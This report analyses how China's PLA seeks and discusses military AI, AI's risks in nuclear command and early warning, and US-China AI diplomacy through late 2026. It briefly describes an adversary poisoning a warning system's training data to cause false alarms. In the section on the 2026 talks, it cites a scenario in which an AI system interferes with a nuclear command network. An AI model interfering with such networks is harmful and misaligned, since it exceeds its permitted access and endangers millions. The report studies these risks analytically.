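The workshop speakers mostly offered informed judgement, whereas Probasco and colleagues at CSET collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Each one described something the PLA wanted and invited companies to offer it. CSET's earlier contract study examined who won the PLA's business, while this one examines what the PLA was trying to buy.

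The researchers picked out the AI-related requests using the same method as the contract study, then translated them with an OpenAI model. They read a large subset themselves, concentrating on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting. They mostly left robots and autonomous vehicles for later papers.

They found that the PLA was interested in AI for every domain of war. It wanted software to predict political unrest from news and social media, recognise submarines from sonar recordings, and track satellites. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another was for a deepfake system that would gather source material in at least ten languages and swap people's faces in videos.

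The PLA's requests fit much of Wilder's forecast. It asked for tools to detect hidden backdoors in networks, generate deepfakes, and combine information from text, audio, images and military sensors. The evidence for automated break-ins is weaker, because many of the cyber requests were for defence and some did not mention AI.

Most of the requests had small budgets, many set deadlines of only three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The researchers concluded that the PLA was mainly experimenting and building prototypes, which is close to the result of applying Raska's framework to swarms.

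The study has limits beyond the absence of classified documents. The researchers did not count requests by type, so readers cannot check the claim of a "persistent focus" on tracking ships and submarines against a figure. The documents are no longer online, and because they are sensitive, the researchers quote them without identifying individual requests. Most importantly, the requests show only what the PLA wanted, and the researchers could not tell whether any of the resulting products worked or entered service.

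### What PLA researchers write about

Wang and colleagues instead studied publications by people in and around the PLA. They reviewed more than 100 journal articles and news pieces from January 2024 to July 2025, drawing on 16 journals. Most of the research concerned the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Its authors wanted AI to speed up individual steps, combine information from different services, coordinate groups of drones and keep data flowing between them.

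PLA writers also worried openly about a shortage of realistic combat data, false signals planted by an enemy, and AI systems that invent facts. Some feared "information cocoons", in which commanders see only the options that the software presents. Two argued that AI would change the fog of war rather than remove it.

These worries suggest that the charge of technological determinism doesn't fit everyone in the PLA. At least some people there share Char's view that training matters, and an article in the PLA's official newspaper, PLA Daily, compared AI to a violin that is only as good as its player. But *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*, a 2026 South China Morning Post article by Liu Zhen, reported that a PLA Daily commentary on the American and Israeli campaign against Iran described AI warfare as being at a "turning point" and urged the PLA to adopt the technology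 faster.

The two American studies also reveal a difficulty with using AI to make up for weak officers, because an officer who cannot assess a situation would struggle to notice when the software has assessed it wrongly. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA wants decision-support software partly because it doesn't trust its officers' judgement. The PLA's own term for these weaknesses is the "five incapables", meaning that some officers cannot assess a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make operational decisions, deploy their forces or handle surprises. Yet Liu Kui of the Nanjing Army Command College, whom Wang and colleagues cite, argues that users of AI must ask it the right questions and understand its limits.

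Wang and colleagues often had to rely on abstracts because they couldn't get full texts online. They found the journals by following leads from one source to another, so they may have missed important work. They also could not tell which articles had influenced the PLA.

### Why outsiders cannot measure AI in use

Despite this evidence, nobody outside the PLA can say what share of its units use AI, or how well they use it. Nouwens writes that an accurate measure is impossible because researchers lack systematic and reliable information. In CSET's 2024 paper *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Sam Bresnick, a co-author of both the contract study and the requests study, also found it hard to tell where either the Chinese or the American military stood, and turned to 59 Chinese-language journal articles for Chinese experts' views of the obstacles.

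The Chinese military's ability to use AI is hard to assess partly because AI is mostly software. Analysts can count warships in satellite photographs, but a drone looks the same whether a person or a program is flying it. Even if analysts confirmed that a program had been installed, they might not know whether a commander relied on its advice or never opened it.

Secrecy also distorts what outsiders see. Wang and colleagues found detailed Chinese news reports about AI in warehouses and training. In PLA publications, they found only conceptual discussion of drones working together or of AI speeding up combat decisions. The PLA may be further ahead in logistics than in combat uses, or it may be more willing to talk about logistics. State media also have reasons to advertise successes and leave out failures.

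Combat would be the clearest test, but the PLA has little recent experience of it. Wang and colleagues suggest watching exercises, new uncrewed systems and purchases instead. It would also help to check what became of the systems that the PLA requested in 2023 and 2024. Their deadlines were short, so many should by now have either arrived or failed. Nouwens proposes using China's progress with civilian decision-making software as a proxy for what the military could achieve. That would give some idea of the technology available to the PLA, but a delivery company's software does not have to cope with an enemy jamming its signals and feeding it false data.

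## Nuclear risk and the AI rivalry between the United States and China

Uncertainty about how the PLA uses AI matters most for nuclear weapons. The main RSIS paper on the subject is *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2025). Harjani was on the RSIS staff, while Maÿlis Mennesson was a master's student at King's College London and an intern at FACTS Asia. NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications, the systems that warn of attack, support decisions on nuclear use and carry the orders.

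Mennesson and Harjani were worried about strategic stability, which means that no nuclear-armed rival has a strong reason to strike first or to race for arms. They put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, compared with roughly 3,700 for the United States and 4,300 for Russia, and described it as the fastest-growing in the world. The situation has since become less stable. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026).

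### What the Biden-Xi statement leaves out

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The agreement was a political statement rather than a treaty. The wording comes from the American account of the meeting, which Lonergan (2026) quotes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*

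Mennesson and Harjani point out that the statement covers only the decision itself. Both countries remain free to use AI in the rest of NC3, where software might interpret satellite and radar data, help draw up plans or predict when equipment will fail. A president could therefore make the final decision while relying on AI for all the information behind it.

The two authors do not want to keep AI out of NC3 altogether. They note that militaries have long automated parts of it, and that AI could identify threats faster and more accurately. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, likewise argues that AI in early warning could help prevent escalation if governments understand the risks better. An earlier RSIS commentary, *Will AI Enhance Decision-Making in the Use of Nuclear Weapons?* (2025), calls AI too risky for nuclear decision-making, but focuses mainly on the decision to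 launch.

### How AI could produce a false warning

Mennesson and Harjani's first worry is a shortage of data. Machine-learning systems need large, good datasets, and secrecy limits what anyone can collect or share about NC3. Nobody has recorded a nuclear missile attack, so developers would have to simulate one. A program trained this way could misclassify something absent from its training data, such as space debris or a routine rocket launch.

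Such an error is more dangerous because an officer under pressure may accept a machine's answer that looks precise and neutral. Mei Ching Liu (2024), in *Military AI Governance*, describes a similar problem with Lavender, a program that Israel allegedly used to help identify targets in Gaza. Critics said its operators had become a "rubber stamp". Liu argued that the debate on military AI rules concentrated on autonomous weapons and neglected software that advises people. AI that interprets warning data for a commander is an example of such software.

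An enemy could also tamper with the training data. Labelling harmless launches as attacks, for example, could train the program to raise false alarms, while labelling attacks as harmless could train it to miss a real one.

Mennesson and Harjani give no example of AI causing a false nuclear warning, and they don't establish how much either country relies on AI in NC3. They base their case on known weaknesses of machine learning. A simple calculation, which is not theirs and uses hypothetical numbers, shows why even a very accurate system could be a problem.

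Suppose a warning system observes 1,000 harmless events a year and mistakes 0.1% of them, or about one a year, for an attack. Suppose also that a real attack has a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in any year, and that the system would always detect it. Over 10,000 years, the system would raise about 10,000 false alarms and one real one. An officer who trusts an alarm because the system is "99.9% accurate" has confused the share of harmless events it classifies correctly with the chance that an alarm is real.

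Cutting the error rate to 0.01% would still leave about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Adding a second sensor, and requiring both to agree before raising an alarm, would help more. If the second sensor were as accurate as the first and made its mistakes independently, there would be one false alarm in 1,000 years, and about one alarm in 11 would be real. But two programs trained on the same scarce data would probably make some of the same mistakes, which would reduce the benefit.

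### When an accurate warning is still dangerous

Dennis Phua, who was about to start a master's degree at the school, argues in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) that a correct warning can still leave leaders unsure what it means. Software might report within seconds that Chinese ships are moving towards Taiwan, but people need longer to judge whether the movement is an exercise, a threat or the start of an invasion. Phua's example is China's Joint Sword-2024A exercise in May 2024, which other governments could plausibly read in several ways.

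Leaders may take precautions before they know the answer. If they send ships of their own, the other side may see this as preparation for an attack and respond, so each government is then reacting partly to the effects of its own precautions.

Phua cites two cases in which leaders held back. In 1983, Soviet warning systems indicated a possible missile attack, but the Soviet Union did not retaliate. In 1995, Russian leaders had to decide whether a rocket launched from Norway was a threat. Both cases show the value of having time to reassess a warning, though he acknowledges that they do not show AI will cause similar crises.

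He suggests that leaders ask four questions before acting on an AI-enabled warning:

- Can others see the response?
- Can we reverse it if the assessment changes?
- Does it create commitments that would be hard to undo?
- Does it narrow our options before we understand what is happening?

Calling extra analysts into a command post raises none of these problems, but sending bombers into the air is immediately visible. The questions are more useful in a slow crisis over Taiwan than after a missile warning, when leaders may have only minutes to decide.

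### Why official silence matters

Mennesson and Harjani found nothing about AI in NC3 in recent US or Chinese AI policies. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan concentrates on winning the AI race, and China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, does not mention military uses. They could not tell whether the two governments had neglected the issue or were staying vague to keep an advantage.

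A rival can't tell either, and may assume the worst. If Beijing wrongly believed that American software could recommend a launch within seconds, it would have a reason to keep its own missiles on higher alert.

Still, a government is unlikely to describe its nuclear command system in a general AI strategy, so the omission is weak evidence of neglect. In a 2021 position paper that Lonergan quotes, China also warned more broadly that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage strategic stability.

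### The AI security dilemma

According to Seow, Jinghan Zeng of City University of Hong Kong, a guest at the February 2026 workshop, said neither country wants to hold back because they are in an AI security dilemma. Each side's advances, even if meant for defence, frighten the other into advances or restrictions of its own. Americans often talk about the danger of China overtaking them, and Zeng argued that the anxiety is mutual.

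Much of the evidence comes from Zeng's study *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*. He examined 140 Chinese-language articles, published between 1988 and 2022, with both "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. Ninety mentioned the United States, and the articles named it more often than all other countries combined.

Interest in the subject was slight until 2015. In late 2014, the United States announced the Third Offset Strategy, which many Chinese strategists understood as a plan to use AI to preserve its military lead. In 2016, Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. The most cited of the 140 articles explained how AlphaGo worked and what it could mean for military decisions. Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defence University, who co-wrote it, warned elsewhere that a country that fell behind in intelligentization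 might never catch up, because a war might not leave it time.

The White House published two AI strategy documents in the same year. China followed in July 2017 with its New Generation AI Development Plan, which some analysts thought closely resembled the American documents. The plan called for AI to support military command and defence equipment.

OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caused a further shock. Zeng told the workshop that it raised fears about China's competitiveness and the Communist Party's control over ideas. China responded by innovating faster and tightening regulation. China's growing capability then added to American fears, which had already led Washington to restrict exports of advanced chips and press its allies to limit technology transfers. Military-civil fusion adds to those fears because the PLA may end up using chips sold to civilian firms.

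The cycle is better understood as two governments continually reacting to each other than as a simple sequence of events. The United States imposed its first broad chip controls in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT's release, so they cannot have been a response to China's reaction to ChatGPT.

According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls in November 2026, three days before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, but that China was ordering few of them while it tried to build its own. This fits Zeng's account, in which restrictions encourage the development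 they are supposed to slow.

His sample is biased, as he partly acknowledges, because people who write about military AI tend to believe in it. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, whom he quotes, warned that adopting AI hastily could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but few others were so cautious. The articles also came from open sources and do not represent the PLA's official position.

The word "dilemma" is questionable because it implies that both sides mainly want security and would relax if they could trust each other. If either one wants superiority for its own sake, reassurance will help less. The US Third Offset Strategy openly aimed to keep an advantage, and China's 2017 plan aimed at world leadership in AI by 2030.

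### Why China avoids binding rules

Zhang Qiaochu of the European University Institute, another guest, told the workshop that China does not act as a single body on AI rules. In Seow's summary, she attributed its caution to competing interests:

| Institution | Main concern | View of AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of National Defence | National security and the American threat | Little support for strong regulation; reluctant to discuss military AI arms control |
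| Cyberspace Administration | Deepfakes and misinformation that could threaten Party control | Wants tighter regulation |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | Innovation | Wants rules that manage risks without holding back development |
| Technology companies | Innovation and commercial freedom | Want as few restrictions as possible |
| Ministry of Foreign Affairs | China's image as a responsible power | Supports global AI governance |

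Liu asked why China had become more active in international discussions around 2022. Zhang replied that China had at first supported legally binding commitments, but rivalry with the United States had made it more cautious, and it now preferred flexible arrangements that would not constrain its military AI.

That answer makes the ministries look less important. If the foreign ministry can promote principles but the defence ministry can block anything binding, China's position on military AI is fairly predictable. In *China and the Ethics of Military AI*, Carrozza and Sverdrup-Thygeson (2026) also see that position as more deliberate. They studied Chinese official, military and academic sources and concluded that China uses ambiguity strategically to balance cooperation abroad with national security. They also found that in Chinese thinking, human control means control led by the Party.

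China's record in 2024 is consistent with either explanation. Harjani (2025) reports in *Military AI Governance in 2024* that China voted for the first UN General Assembly committee resolution on military AI but did not co-sponsor it. China also declined to endorse the Blueprint for Action from that year's summit in South Korea on responsible military AI. Harjani cautions against reading this as opposition.

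A treaty faces obstacles besides China. The UN talks on lethal autonomous weapons work by consensus, and after almost a decade the participants still disagreed about how to define the weapons and whether to ban all of them or only those that cannot comply with the laws of war.

### How China's neighbours are responding

Mae Chow and Miguel Alberto Gomez, of the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, told the workshop that China's advances in military AI were making Chinese policy circles more confident while the United States and its allies felt more threatened. Like Char, they warned that the technology would achieve little without training and organisational change.

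Brian Waidelich, of the Center for Naval Analyses in the United States, thought South Korea had adopted military AI faster than Japan, although the two faced similar threats. South Korea makes defence decisions more centrally, tries new systems in demonstration units before spreading them, and sets firmer targets for personnel and capabilities. Japan divides authority more widely and has concentrated on manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft operate as one unit. Asked about Japan's militarist past, Waidelich said it might encourage caution but was not the whole explanation.

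South Korea and Japan also have shrinking populations, and Waidelich said AI could help them keep their forces ready with fewer people. They would therefore have a reason to automate even if the PLA stopped modernising. Attributing all of their new drones to fear of China would exaggerate the security dilemma.

Southeast Asian countries have less military power, but they can help to set rules. Only three of them, Brunei, the Philippines and Singapore, endorsed the 2024 blueprint, according to Harjani. He saw an opportunity in the defence ministers' meeting of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its wider format, ADMM-Plus, includes China and the United States. The ASEAN ministers adopted a joint statement on AI in defence in February 2025, a month after his paper appeared.

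In *AI in Defence*, RSIS researcher Abdul Rahman (2025) suggested that joint exercises could test AI and help governments develop confidence-building measures, such as giving notice before deploying drones near maritime borders and agreeing on a minimum level of human oversight. He was also concerned about drones making small attacks cheaper and more frequent, citing the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, in which deepfakes spread widely and both sides used swarm tactics.

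ASEAN could make confusing encounters at sea less likely, and such encounters might start the cycle of precautions Phua describes. It has no say over how the United States and China build their warning systems.

### Whether military AI weakens deterrence

Seow's introduction to the workshop report has a calmer tone than Mennesson and Harjani's paper. It presents AI as able to strengthen armed forces "without necessarily destabilising deterrence". Seow attributes this point to the discussions, but his summaries don't identify who made it or give their reasons.

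The two positions are compatible as they stand. Mennesson and Harjani did not argue that all military AI is destabilising, and software that manages a warehouse may have no effect on nuclear forces. The disagreement would be about AI in warning and command. To justify their fears, Mennesson and Harjani would need evidence that AI causes more false alarms than the systems it replaces, or leaves people less able to catch them. Someone defending the calmer view would need to show that AI catches mistakes older systems miss, and that leaders use any time it saves to check the warning. Test results and records of past alarms could help settle this, but governments are unlikely to publish them.

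Daniel Balazs of RSIS encouraged Chow and Gomez to examine the argument that Chinese military AI strengthens stability by preventing the United States from gaining unchecked dominance in the region, though he did not endorse the argument himself. The argument appears to have a following, since the Chinese authors Zeng read for his study tended to see American AI as a source of instability that China had to counterbalance.

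Some Americans also worry about an imbalance in AI capabilities. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) starts from the principle that nuclear deterrence works when each side's weapons can survive a first strike. If AI helped one country find and destroy the other's missiles, that condition would fail, but the other country might restore it by catching up in AI.

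But the two countries could be evenly matched and still be unstable. If both learned to find each other's missile submarines, each would have more reason to strike first. The PLA has requested software that recognises submarines from sonar recordings, which could help it protect Chinese submarines or hunt American ones.

Supporters of the balance argument would therefore have to show that China's AI mainly protects its ability to retaliate, and that Chinese leaders, not only people who write journal articles, think in these terms. They would also have to explain why the United States should respond with restraint when it has usually responded to Chinese progress with tighter controls.

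### US-China talks in late 2026

Mennesson and Harjani thought further steps after the Biden-Xi statement were unlikely in the short term. But in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to open a government dialogue on AI, two years after the last official one, according to Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*.

During Xi's visit to Washington in September, the two governments agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both sides' announcements, which match closely except that the Americans call AI "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term.

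Lonergan classifies these steps as confidence-building measures rather than arms control because they are voluntary and include no way to verify or enforce them. An incident channel could still be useful. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a scenario in which an AI system interferes with a nuclear command network, leaving Washington or Beijing minutes to decide whether the other government has attacked. A channel would let the suspected government quickly deny ordering the interference, but the denial would help only if the other side believed it.

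The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". In Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", without mentioning military use. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

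Bessent's version goes further than the 2024 statement because it covers conventional as well as nuclear operations. But both have the same gap, because a commander who approved a strike on the basis of a false AI warning would still count as a human involved in the decision. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
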